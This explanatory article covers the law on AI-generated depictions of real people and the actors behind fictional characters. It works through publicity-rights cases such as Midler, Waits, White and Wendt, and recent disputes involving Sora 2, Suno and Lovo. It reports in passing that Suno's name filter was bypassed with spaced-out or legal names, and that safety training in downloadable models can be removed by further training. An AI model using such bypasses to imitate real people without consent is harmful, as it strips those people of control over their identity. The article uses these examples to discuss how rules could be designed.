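# Real people and fictional roles in AI-generated content

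## The problem and the rights involved

Generative AI models can produce pictures, video, speech and text that show real people doing things they never did. Often the person appears in a fiction, such as a film character with the actor's face, a politician in costume, a singer's voice on a song she never sang, or an invented person who happens to look like a real one. Anyone who runs such a model has to decide which of these it should make, and anyone who runs a site where people post them has to decide which to allow. Both rely on law that judges and legislators wrote for billboards, chewing gum and television news, and on company rules that are only a few years old.

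Five requests that a user might type cover most of the difficulty.

1. Make a soap advertisement with Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug maker in the television series *Breaking Bad*, and give him the face of Bryan Cranston, who played him.
2. Draw Walter White again, with a face that is not Cranston's.
3. Make a campaign video in which our city's serving mayor is a comic-book villain.
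4. Invent an actress for a short film. (The woman in the result does not exist, but she looks a good deal like an actress who is working now.)
5. Set up a chatbot that talks to fans as a living singer, and label it parody.

The soap advertisement resembles real cases. Cranston has returned to the role on *The Simpsons*, on *Saturday Night Live* and in anti-littering advertisements, as Edwards (2026) recounts in *Every Time Bryan Cranston Played Walter White Outside Of Breaking Bad*. He could accept or refuse those appearances. He had no such choice in October 2025, when OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced clips with his voice and likeness during its invitation-only release. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

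### One output, three interests

Two groups complained about Sora 2 that month. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, objected to videos that copied its members' films, shows and characters. MPR News (2025) carried an example in which SpongeBob SquarePants prepares illegal drugs, and no real person's face appears. SAG-AFTRA objected on behalf of performers. The soap advertisement would give both groups a grievance, and settling with one would not settle with the other. The soap maker could license Walter White from the studio and still be refused the use of Cranston's face, or the reverse.

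Cranston stands to lose control of his identity, whether an advertisement flatters him or makes him look bad. The mayor's reputation is at stake. The singer may care most about her privacy if the chatbot invents secrets about her family and fans believe them.

If Walter White is redrawn without Cranston's face, the name, story and black hat that remain belong to the studio, and Cranston has a complaint only if the drawing still brings him to mind. The mayor's video involves a comics publisher if the villain is the Joker, but no outside owner if the campaign invented the villain. The chatbot involves a record company once it copies recordings. In 2023 a song called "Heart on My Sleeve", whose AI-made vocals imitated the rapper Drake and the singer The Weeknd, passed fifteen million views online, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Copyrighting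 People* (2024), by the law professor Jennifer Rothman, describes how Universal Music Group got the streaming services to take the song down by asserting copyright in existing recordings and compositions. The company did not rely on the singers' rights in their own voices.

The public has an interest in being able to make and see this content. Voters can learn something from a rude campaign video, and film-makers need to invent characters without checking whether they resemble a real person. American publicity law has traditionally covered only advertisements and merchandise, and Sheffner (2026), in *From Merchandise to Movies*, argues that it should not apply to films, parody or political comment. He is a lawyer at the Motion Picture Association, writing in his own name. The studios have interests on both sides, because they want to stop others from using their characters but also want room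 to portray real people in their own films. The public also has an interest in not being deceived, which weighs against the maker of a video that looks like real footage.

### The rights

The right of publicity is a person's right, mostly under US state law, to control commercial use of their identity. It covers name and likeness, and in some states voice or anything else that identifies the person.

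The right of publicity began with a dispute between two chewing gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had contracts with baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs to sell its gum, and Topps signed some of the same players. Topps argued that a photograph could at most violate a player's privacy, which was personal to him and could not be sold, so Haelan's contracts were only promises by the players not to sue. A majority of the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953). Judge Jerome Frank wrote that a man has, besides his privacy, a right in "the publicity value of his photograph", and that he may grant it exclusively to somebody else. He added that actors and ball-players mostly do not mind their faces appearing on buses and trains as long as they are paid. Because the right can be granted this way, the party who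 objects to an AI-generated output may be a company with a contract and not the person depicted.

The U.S. Supreme Court weighed the right against free speech in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, asked a television reporter not to film his roughly fifteen-second act at an Ohio county fair in 1972. The reporter returned the next day on his producer's instructions and filmed all of it, and the station showed it on the eleven o'clock news. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not excuse the station from paying if Ohio chose to give Zacchini a claim. The majority distinguished his claim from one about reputation because he did not object to publicity, and in such cases "the only question is who gets to do the publishing".

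*Zacchini* is a narrow decision that covers the broadcast of a performer's entire act and leaves open how to treat anything less. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, would have looked first at what the station did with the film, not at how much of the act it showed. He would have protected a routine news report, because he feared that editors would otherwise drop stories whenever they were unsure whether they were protected. Anyone writing a rule for a model must likewise choose whether to start from how much of the person an output uses or from what the output is for.

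Lawyers also disagree about what the right is for, and their answers lead to different results. *Trademark Law*, a casebook (Beebe, 2014), lists several proposed purposes: preventing endorsements that mislead buyers, respecting a person's say over how others present them, rewarding the work that went into a public persona, and giving celebrities a reason to do more of whatever made them famous. Suppose the soap advertisement carries a large notice that Cranston had nothing to do with it. The notice removes most of the harm if the right exists to keep buyers from being misled, but almost none if it exists to protect Cranston's say over how others present him. A sportsman who opposes alcohol would likewise object to appearing in a beer advertisement, even with such a notice.

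Copyright protects original works fixed in a lasting form. American courts have increasingly accepted that it can also protect a character separately from the film or book the character comes from, and Rothman traces this development to *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Copyright does not protect people as such. In a case that the singer Bette Midler brought against Ford, a federal appeals court wrote in 1988 that "a voice is not copyrightable". Copyright can protect recordings of a person, however, and Rothman warns that whoever owns them may use them to control the person recorded.

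False endorsement is a claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, against uses of a person's identity that are likely to make buyers think the person sponsors or approves a product. Tom Waits, who refuses to let his music be used in advertisements, won such a claim after Frito-Lay hired an impersonator to sing like him. The claim requires commercial use and likely consumer confusion, as the law firm Jenner & Block notes in *US Copyright Office Issues Digital Replica Report*, so it applies much more readily to a product advertisement than to a campaign video.

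Defamation is the publication of a false factual statement that injures someone. A public figure, such as a mayor, must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Right of Publicity*, Lee (2023) expects this rule to defeat many complaints about AI-made video, since courts are slow to read drama as a statement of fact. False light is a similar claim, covering publicity that presents a person falsely in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It also requires knowledge or recklessness, but not damage to the person's reputation. Several states, including New York and Texas, do not recognise the claim.

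### Which law applies

Publicity rights vary from state to state, and the number of states that have them is uncertain. Beebe counted 31 in 2014, and Lee counted about 38 in 2023. Sheffner writes that virtually every state gives a remedy to someone whose face is used on a billboard without permission, but he includes states that call this a privacy right. In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office listed Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina as states with no right of publicity in statute or case law.

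Where the right exists, its scope varies. New York's statute applies to advertising and "the purposes of trade". California's applies to merchandise and advertising, sets minimum damages of $750, and exempts news, sports broadcasts and political campaigns, which bears directly on the mayor. California judges have separately recognised a broader right that can cover material that merely reminds people of someone. Indiana protects gestures and mannerisms. According to Lee, an unlicensed celebrity impersonator breaks the law in New Jersey, Tennessee and California but not in Nevada, and a person's voice is protected in California but not in Michigan. After death, the right lasts 20 years in Virginia, 100 in Indiana, and in Tennessee for as long as someone keeps exploiting it. A model used in all these states needs either information about where its output will appear or a single rule for all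 of them.

The Copyright Office concluded from this patchwork that Congress should act urgently. Rothman disagreed about the urgency. *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas*, on her website, the Right of Publicity Roadmap, lists publicity, privacy, false endorsement and unfair competition among the claims that probably already cover digital replicas. Meanwhile, some states have passed their own replica laws.

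The United Kingdom has no general right of publicity. A celebrity there usually sues for passing off, a claim against traders who misrepresent a connection between their goods and someone else. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 against the radio station Talksport, which had doctored a photograph to replace the mobile phone in his hand with a radio. Rihanna won a similar case against Topshop over a T-shirt that buyers might have thought she had approved. Without such a misrepresentation the claim fails, and the person has to rely on defamation, misuse of private information or data protection law.

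Countries in the European Union mostly treat a person's image as part of their personality. French and German law both require consent to publish a picture of someone, with exceptions, above all for news. The EU's data protection regulation also applies, because a recognisable picture or voice of a living person is personal data, and whoever processes it needs a lawful basis. The American idea that publicity can be bought and sold has drawn interest there too. A chapter of the collection *Intellectual Property at the Edge* discusses whether the French have a *Haelan* case of their own.

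### Where a rule can act

A model maker can apply a rule to the request before the model generates anything. This check takes little compute, and the request is often the only place where the user states a purpose, such as work for a client who sells soap. But a filter that looks for names will miss a request for "the chemistry teacher from that New Mexico drug series", and a request for an invented actress contains no real name to match. The filter will also block a journalist who names Cranston for good reason.

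The maker can instead train the model to decide whether to refuse, ask what the picture is for, or draw Walter White with a different face. A trained model can weigh context that a list of names can't capture. But its decisions can also change with the wording of a request, and the maker has to test the model to find out what rule it has learned. In models that anyone can download, this training is the only safeguard that comes with the file, and a user with some skill can remove it with further training.

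A check on the finished output catches Cranston's face whether or not anyone typed his name, but it cannot detect whether the person shown gave permission. ABC News reported in *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) that in December 2026 First Line Films released a clip from the historical film *As Deep as the Grave* with an AI-generated Val Kilmer. A frame of such a clip looks the same with or without a contract. To catch the invented actress's accidental resemblance to a real one, the checker would need a reference file of working actresses' faces, which raises its own privacy questions.

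After publication, platforms handle most of the enforcement through complaints, labels and removal. By then the caption, the account and the audience's reaction are visible, but the harm has started and the injured person has to search for the content. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material. The Copyright Office nonetheless recommended liability for distributing an unauthorised replica, but not for creating one, and only where the distributor actually knows what it is.

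Platforms' duties also vary. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most claims over what users post, with an exception for intellectual property law. Sheffner explains that the federal appeals court for California limits this exception to federal rights, while the one for Pennsylvania extends it to state rights, so the singer might have a publicity claim against a platform in Philadelphia but not in Los Angeles. For intimate images, however, a 2025 federal law requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice.

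A written policy needs one of these checks to enforce it. When Sora 2 generated Bryan Cranston's likeness, OpenAI already required people to opt in before the system could use their voice or likeness, according to Investing.com's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI address AI likeness issue in Sora 2* (2025). The company expressed regret and tightened its controls, and TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that it had agreed to work on them with SAG-AFTRA and the large talent agencies.

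### The order of the questions

When judging an output, it saves effort to ask first whether viewers or listeners would recognise a real person in it, because if they would not, that person has little basis for a claim. If they would, the next question is whether the claim belongs to the actor, the owner of the character or both, and, if the face is invented, whether it looks too much like a real person's. After that come the questions of how much the work adds of its own, whether it is parody or satire, and whether anyone could mistake it for a record of real events. Digital replica laws and the rules of companies and platforms come next, because they can forbid what the earlier answers would allow. It then makes sense to look at how current models behave, write a rule for them, and test it on the soap advertisement and the other four requests.

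## Deciding whether a real person is recognisable

A real person is usually easy to recognise from a name or a clear photograph. Many AI outputs have neither, such as a song in a familiar voice with no credit, or a Walter White redrawn with a stranger's face. American appeals courts faced the same problem in five advertising cases between 1974 and 1992. Some of the advertisers used very little of the person's identity, and all of them lost on appeal.

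### Sound-alike singers

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, planned a series of television commercials with hit songs of the seventies and tried to get the original singers. Bette Midler's manager refused when he learned that the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to imitate it as closely as she could. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture. Several people told Midler that it sounded exactly like her.

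The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, sent the case to trial. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), Judge John Noonan reasoned that the agency had wanted a sound-alike because Midler's voice was valuable to it. He held that her voice was an attribute of her identity, worth whatever the market would have paid her to sing. His rule covers only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It does not cover the song. Nancy Sinatra had lost a similar case against Goodyear in 1970 because she claimed rights in "These Boots Are Made For Walkin'", which the company had licensed. Midler eventually won $400,000, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law.

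Tom Waits's case added a measure of how close the imitation has to be. Frito-Lay's agency based a radio commercial for corn chips on his song "Step Right Up". It auditioned singers and found Stephen Carter, a fan who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he probably sounded too much like Waits to get the job. The agency recorded a safer version with another singer and told Frito-Lay about the legal risk, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's version. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for misappropriating his voice.

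On appeal the companies argued that they had copied only Waits's style, which anyone may copy. Judge Robert Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, upheld the verdict because the trial judge had already required the jury to find that people familiar with Waits's voice believed he was singing, not just that the commercial reminded them of him. The companies also objected that every voice is identifiable to someone. Boochever replied that jurors could use common sense, helped by recordings and expert witnesses, to decide whether a voice is distinctive enough to protect.

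In both cases, federal judges were interpreting California law before the state's courts had ruled on the question. *Voice Misappropriation in California*, an article by the law firm McPherson LLP, reports that a California appeals court agreed with them in 2001, but in a ruling that lawyers cannot cite.

### Cases with no face or voice

A television commercial for Winston cigarettes used a photograph of the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher in his car, but viewers could not see his features. The advertisers had changed the car's number and added a spoiler, but kept its white pinpointing, oval medallion and solid red colour. Some viewers correctly worked out whose car it was and assumed that he endorsed the cigarettes. The trial judge ruled against him because nobody could recognise his face. In *Motschenbacher v. RJ Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1974), the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling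 because the car's decorations were enough to identify him.

*Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983) concerned a two-word phrase associated with Johnny Carson, who presented *The Tonight Show*. His announcer introduced him each night with "Here's Johnny". A Michigan firm rented out portable toilets under that name and added the slogan "The World's Foremost Commodian". Its founder admitted that he would probably not have chosen the name if people had not associated it with Carson.

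The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and nearby states, did not think customers would be confused about who was behind the toilets. It still accepted Carson's publicity claim, by two votes to one, because the firm had exploited his identity, which it could do without using his name or likeness. The majority added that calling the firm "J. W. Carson Portable Toilet" would have used his name but not his identity as a celebrity. Judge Cornelia Kennedy, dissenting, did not want the right to cover phrases that people merely associate with someone.

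Vanna White, the hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, objected to a Samsung advertisement for video recorders that showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside the show's letter board, in a pose for which she was famous. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." According to the court's opinion, which Beebe reprints, the advertising agency chose the outfit to resemble hers, and Samsung and the agency called it the "Vanna White" ad. Unlike the other celebrities in the campaign, White had neither consented nor received payment.

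The Ninth Circuit held in 1992 that the robot was not White's "likeness" under California's statute, because its features were mechanical rather than copied from hers. By two votes to one, it let her go to trial on the state's broader, judge-made right of publicity. The majority reasoned that the most famous people are also the easiest to evoke without a name, face or voice, so advertisers could easily get around a fixed list of forbidden methods. It imagined a robot in a red basketball uniform with the number 23, dunking one-handed with its tongue out. Any basketball fan would know the advertisement was about Michael Jordan, though no single detail identifies him. A jury awarded White $403,000 in 1994.

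### The dissent in White's case

When the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote a dissent, joined by two colleagues, protesting that "it's now a tort for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity". He argued that new work builds on earlier work, so every new property right takes something from later creators and the public. Copyright and trademark law make up for this with limits. Copyright expires, leaves ideas free and allows fair use, and a trademark owner normally has to show that buyers are likely to be confused. In his view, the majority had given White a right without comparable limits.

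Kozinski also argued that readers thought of White because of the *Wheel of Fortune* board, not the robot's face or dress, so the court had given her a right in "what she does for a living". The board belonged to somebody else, and if White could stop a use that the show's owner had licensed, a state right would interfere with federal copyright. This conflict came up again over robots modelled on characters from *Cheers*.

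The best answer to Kozinski is that a right against evocation can be limited by the purpose of the use instead of by a list of cues. Samsung was selling video recorders. Its agency chose the details so that readers would think of White, who was not paid, although other celebrities were paid for similar use. If only a name or a face counted, an advertiser she had turned down could dress up a robot and get most of what it had wanted to buy.

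This answer is convincing for advertisements that are meant to remind people of someone. It is much weaker for films, jokes and political cartoons, where the reminder is often the point, and it does not help when nobody intended the resemblance. Kozinski's point about the cues is also still good, because a person has less reason to control a set or a phrase that other people made. It would be sensible for a model to treat an advertisement as using a person if it is meant to remind people of them, and to require more in other cases, such as the belief that the Waits jury had to find.

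### What the statutes list

Many publicity statutes list what they protect. New York's covers a person's "name, portrait, picture or voice" and requires written consent. California's covers name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, and applies only to knowing use. In California, a photograph counts if a viewer can reasonably tell with the naked eye that it shows the person complaining, and people who merely happened to be in a crowd have no claim.

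Such lists leave gaps. Noonan found that California's statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own and "likeness" meant a visual image. Tennessee closed this gap in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the real voice or a simulation. A Nashville singer whose voice an AI model imitates can therefore rely on the statute itself.

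A statute that lists only a few protected features can still protect more people than the judge-made rule. The rule from Midler's case covers only professional singers with widely known voices, while New York's statute protects "any person". If the soap advertisement with the redrawn Walter White does not name Cranston or copy his face or voice, he would have little basis for a claim under New York's list, but in California he could argue that the hat, the beard and the setting evoke him.

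### AI voices and music

In September 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. She had voiced an AI assistant in the film *Her* (2013). In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky, and Altman posted the single word "her". Johansson said her closest friends could not tell Sky's voice from hers, and that Altman had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. Her lawyers wrote to ask how the company had made the voice. OpenAI withdrew it, and no court ruled on the dispute.

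Under the rule in Midler's case, what Johansson's friends heard is relevant to whether the voice was recognisable, but she would also have had to show deliberate imitation. Altman's invitations and his post suggest it was deliberate. OpenAI said that a different actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice, and the *Washington Post* reported that the company had hired her months before Altman approached Johansson. If that is right, the actress was not imitating anyone, and a rule based on resemblance alone would stop her from selling her own voice. Even so, the post encouraged the public to hear Johansson in Sky, much as Samsung's letter board showed readers whom the robot stood for.

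The aim is clearer when a company clones a voice, because it starts from the person's own recordings. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say that Lovo, which sells AI voices, told them it wanted their recordings only for internal and academic research. It then sold clones under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman" to customers who used them in podcasts and advertisements, according to *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

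In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the copyright claim over the clones, because they mimicked the actors' recordings without reproducing them. He let the claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection and publicity laws go ahead. Loeb & Loeb explain that Lovo argued that a recent amendment about digital replicas of dead people left living people without protection. The judge disagreed. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the actors still had to prove their account. Neither actor is famous, which might have defeated their claims under the rule in Midler's case.

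A larger case concerns Suno, a service that generates songs from text prompts. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, David Lowery of the band Cracker and two other musicians sued it in Boston on 31 August 2026 under state publicity laws and an Illinois law about biometric data. They made no copyright claim, as Music Business Worldwide noted in *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

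The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes songs that Suno generated when the plaintiffs' side entered only a musician's name. The prompt "jason isbell" produced an Americana song with what the complaint describes as his clear male vocals and country twang, and "Guy Forsyth", the name of one of the plaintiffs, produced a blues-rock song titled "Guy Forsyth". The complaint infers that any identifying features in these songs come from how Suno trained and built its system, since the prompts contained only a name.

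The examples differ in strength. The plaintiffs hear the blues musician Buddy Guy's timbre and phrasing in one song, and if listeners who know his records agree, that song is close to the Midler and Waits commercials. The evidence for the saxophonist Ed Calle, a fourth plaintiff, is Latin jazz with saxophone flourishes and a picture of palm trees, which would suit many musicians. Whoever typed his name also knew whom to listen for, and so may have found a resemblance that other listeners would not. Songs titled with a musician's name are easier to judge, because every publicity statute covers names.

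According to the *Class Action Complaint*, an instrumentalist's or composer's "recognizable musical persona" identifies the person as much as a voice does. This goes further than Waits's case, in which his own lawyer agreed that the law did not protect style. Isbell and the other plaintiffs say they claim no rights over a genre or style, so the court may have to decide how to distinguish a musician's identity from their style.

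In the biometric claim, the plaintiffs allege that Suno computed and stored measurements of singers' voices, such as pitch contours and breath dynamics, without the written consent that Illinois requires. If so, Suno could be liable even if its songs did not sound like any particular singer.

Suno asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. On 24 November 2026 the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint adding sixteen more musicians or their estates, including The Chicks and the heirs of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day in light of the new filing, as Houghton (2026) reported in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*. The denial was procedural, and she has not ruled on whether the claims are sound.

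The amended complaint also covers Suno's v6 model, released in September 2026, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The plaintiffs argue that a record label's licence does not include the performer's identity. According to Houghton, they allege that typing "Willie Colón" into v6 still produces salsa with trombone and puts his name in the lyrics. Suno says its current models turn artists' names into general descriptions of music.

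### A test for recognition

A tester should first establish who would recognise the person. The Waits jury had to consider people familiar with his voice, and this is a good standard for other cues too, because close friends may recognise someone from almost nothing and people who have never heard of the person can't recognise them at all. The tester can play or show the output, without the prompt, title or caption, to people who know the person's work and ask whether it brings anyone to mind. Only afterwards should the tester ask whether they think that person took part. Including an ordinary song or picture of the same type helps, because if listeners say "Tom Waits" after any gravelly blues song, their answer is little evidence that the disputed song is recognisable as him.

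The next step is to remove the cues one at a time to find out which ones people relied on. If nobody thinks of Vanna White once the letter board is gone, most of the recognition came from the show, and Kozinski's objection applies. If people still name Waits after the lyrics and arrangement have changed, the voice identifies him. The result also indicates which state's statute could apply and what a model would have to change.

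The remaining question is whether the requester meant to evoke the person. Young & Rubicam's instructions to Hedwig are clear evidence of intent, as is a prompt that describes only one possible person. An earlier refusal by the person is also evidence, since it shows that the requester wanted them in particular. A resemblance can also be accidental, as when an invented actress happens to look like a real one, and such cases need separate treatment. But when a resemblance is doubtful, evidence of intent is a good reason to treat it as a use of the person.

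A list of blocked names only helps with deciding whether a user is aiming at a real person. It would have caught Young & Rubicam's instructions to Hedwig, but not an order for toilets called "Here's Johnny". According to the *Class Action Complaint*, users could easily get around Suno's filter. Typing "t o m w a i t s" produced a gravelly blues song, and "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", the real name of the rapper Common, produced reflective hip-hop with soul samples. A filter can hardly block Common's stage name without blocking an ordinary English word.

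Suno used to reject prompts with artists' names. More recently it has replaced the name with a list of styles, so that "taylor swift" becomes "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop". The plaintiffs say that after Suno rejected the name of the salsa singer Hector Lavoe, it still produced a song that imitated his bright, slightly nasal voice. Lovo's customers would not have set off a name filter, because they chose a voice called "Kyle Snow".

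To catch such cases, a model maker has to examine the output. For a voice, this means comparing it with recordings of real singers. Automatic comparison usually relies on stored measurements of each singer's voice, and in Illinois the maker may need the singer's written consent to keep them.

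## Separating an actor from a character they played

A picture of Bryan Cranston as Walter White shows both a real actor and a fictional character, and the rights to each usually belong to different parties. The studio's copyright in the character covers his name, history, and way of talking and dressing, as well as the right to use him in sequels, toys and other new works. Cranston controls the commercial use of his own face and voice, except where he has signed that control away. Actors' contracts often let studios sell merchandise showing them in the role, though how much they allow depends on the wording.

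Rerunning the original series does not raise this problem. In *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), a California appeals court held that actors could not use the state's publicity statute to stop a company from distributing a film in which they had performed, because that would have been a claim over the film's copyright. But Cranston gives no performance in an AI-generated clip of Walter White. The leading American case about this kind of new work involved two robots in airport bars.

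### The robots at the bar

*Cheers*, an American television comedy that ran for eleven years, was set in a Boston bar. George Wendt played Norm, a fat accountant who was often out of work, and John Ratzenberger played Cliff, a know-it-all postman. No other actor ever played either of these regulars. Host International bought a licence from Paramount, the copyright owner, to open *Cheers* bars in airports, and wanted to seat moving figures of Norm and Cliff in them.

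According to Wendt, whose account appears in the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Thinking About George Wendt, Actor and Advertising Law Icon*, Host asked for permission to use his likeness and went ahead after he refused. Paramount advised Host to turn the figures into a "friendly neighborhood couple", but Host made cosmetic changes instead and named them Hank and Bob. One was fat and the other wore a postman's uniform. They moved a little and played recorded quips.

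The actors sued under California's right of publicity and the federal law against false endorsement, and Paramount joined the case on Host's side. A federal judge in Los Angeles relied on photographs and ruled against the actors without a trial. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit told the judge to look at the robots themselves. The judge compared them with the two men in the courtroom, found no similarity except that one robot, like one of the actors, was heavier than the other, and again ruled against the actors without a trial.

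In *Wendt v. Host International, Inc.* (1997), the Ninth Circuit judges also inspected the robots and disagreed with the lower court. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that a reasonable jury might find them sufficiently like the actors. The Ninth Circuit had earlier ruled that Samsung's robot was not a "likeness" of Vanna White, but left open whether a caricature or an impressionistic resemblance could be one.

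Host and Paramount also argued that the figures used only the identities of Norm and Cliff, which belonged to Paramount, and that the actors could not base a claim on a bar set they did not own. The actors agreed that they had no rights in the characters, but said that their own physical likeness had commercial value to Host. Fletcher accepted that they owed much of their fame to *Cheers*, but held that actors do not lose control over the commercial use of their likeness by playing a fictional character. She left it to a jury to decide whether Host was trying to profit from the resemblance.

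On false endorsement, the actors had evidence that Host saw their association with the bars as "a major drawing card". They also said strangers had greeted them with remarks like "Hey George, I just had a drink with you in Kansas City". The remark suggests that customers thought of Wendt by name, but it sounds like a joke and is weak evidence that anyone believed he had approved the bars. Ratzenberger's evidence of possible financial harm is more persuasive. He had turned down small breweries because he hoped to advertise for a large one, and a robot that had his features and helped sell beer could make him less valuable to a large brewery.

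The full court refused to rehear the case in December 1999, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take it in 2000, and the parties settled before a jury decided whether the robots looked like the actors.

### The copyright owner's case

Judge Alex Kozinski, who had dissented from the ruling for Vanna White, did so again in the Ninth Circuit's *Wendt v. Host International, Inc* (1999), joined by two colleagues. The conflict with copyright was hypothetical in White's case because Samsung had no licence for *Wheel of Fortune*. Host did have a licence for *Cheers*, so state law interfered with a use that the copyright owner had approved.

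Kozinski argues that the copyright in *Cheers* includes the right to make derivative works, which are new works based on the old one, and that a robot of Norm is one, just as a poster or a sequel would be. He adds that federal law overrides state rights equivalent to copyright. He reasons that because millions of viewers see Wendt and Ratzenberger as Norm and Cliff, nobody can use the characters without bringing the actors to mind. If the actors can forbid whatever brings them to mind, they can forbid use of the characters, and Paramount's copyright is worth much less than Congress intended.

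Kozinski illustrated the danger with *Seinfeld*, another television comedy. He imagined its owners making a new series in which Wayne Knight, who played the fat postman Newman, did not want to appear. They hire another large actor, who reminds viewers of Knight once he puts on the uniform. Under the court's approach, he argued, Knight could take them to trial even though everyone would know that the new actor was somebody else, so the producers would have to cast a thin actor as Newman to be safe.

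Kozinski added that the actors could have negotiated for control of the characters before they left the show. He relied on a 1986 decision by the federal appeals court in Chicago that baseball players could not use publicity rights to block telecasts whose copyright their clubs owned. He also objected that California law was deciding what Host could display in Kansas City and Cleveland. He argued that a themed bar with talking figures is closer to a play than to an advertisement, and pointed out that Host had not put Wendt's face on a billboard with a beer logo.

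The example of the recast postman is strong because a studio must be able to replace an actor without paying him. But a new actor playing Newman would have his own face, whereas Wendt and Ratzenberger said that Host had built its robots to look like them. If that was true, Host had used the actors' own likenesses, which recasting would not do.

The argument from contracts is weaker. Paramount could equally have bought the right to make figures of the actors, and its advice to recast the robots suggests it was not sure it had. The baseball case concerned broadcasts of games the players had played, and *Fleet* concerned a film the actors had performed in, but Wendt had never performed in Kansas City.

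Fletcher's opinion also has a gap, because she did not say which features belonged to the actors and which to their roles. A fat man at the corner of the bar with a postman beside him is roughly what the script describes. If the trial judge was right that the faces were totally different, the actors' case rested largely on the characters, Norm and Cliff. The opinion establishes only that a jury might find a resemblance, so a company that wants to use a character cannot plan around it.

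One way to separate an actor from a character is to imagine the studio recasting the role. Traits the new actor would take on belong to the character, and the rest belong to the original actor. Norm's seat, his beer and his jokes about being out of work would stay, but Wendt's face would not. Norm's weight is harder to classify because the studio might or might not cast another fat actor. Walter White's hat, glasses, goatee and shaved head would stay, so a model could reproduce them under a licence from the studio but would still have to change the actor's face. Using new names and making small cosmetic changes, as Host did, does not help if people can still recognise the actor's face.

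Most people who use a public AI model could not rely on Kozinski's argument, because it protects Paramount and its licensees. A soap maker who types "Walter White" has no rights in the character to raise in defence against Cranston's claim, and may face a second claim from the studio. The disagreement between Fletcher and Kozinski matters most when the studio itself uses the model, or when the character's copyright has expired.

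### Actors who were the character

Some characters would hardly exist without the actor who played them, so imagining another actor in the role does little to separate the two. Three older cases deal with this problem in different ways.

Bela Lugosi played the Count in Universal's *Dracula* (1931) and died in 1956. From 1960, Universal licensed companies to sell Dracula merchandise, and Lugosi's son and widow sued. The trial judge agreed with them that Universal had been licensing Lugosi's own likeness. In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment by four votes to three, holding that only Lugosi could have exploited his name and likeness, and only while he was alive.

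The majority therefore did not have to say whether Lugosi could have stopped Universal himself. Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with the result, thought he could not have. Lugosi had played a part somebody else created, and in Mosk's view he had no more claim to Dracula than actors who have played Hamlet have to Hamlet. Mosk made an exception for performers who invent their own characters. Twenty years later, judges on both sides of the *Cheers* case drew on *Lugosi*, with Kozinski quoting Mosk and Fletcher citing the court's opinion for the rule that an actor keeps the rights to his likeness.

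California's legislature later gave heirs a right of their own, which now lasts 70 years after death. For Lugosi, it expired in August 2026. The American copyright in the 1931 film expires at the end of December, so from January 2027 neither Universal's copyright nor California's statute will prevent a model from drawing the film's Count with Lugosi's face. Anyone could already draw a different Dracula based on Bram Stoker's 1897 novel. The two rights expire within months of each other only by coincidence, and Indiana's protection, which lasts 100 years, will continue for decades.

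Stan Laurel and Oliver Hardy gave their screen characters their own names. After both men had died, their widows and a company that had been granted the rights sued the Hal Roach studio over merchandise. The studio argued that owning the copyrights in their films was enough. In *Price v. Hal Roach Studios* (1975), a federal judge in New York ruled for the widows because Laurel and Hardy had portrayed themselves and developed their own characters, while Lugosi had interpreted a fictional one. New York's highest court has since held that the state's right of publicity exists only under its statute. The case is therefore a poor guide to New York law today, but its distinction between an invented persona and an interpreted role is still useful.

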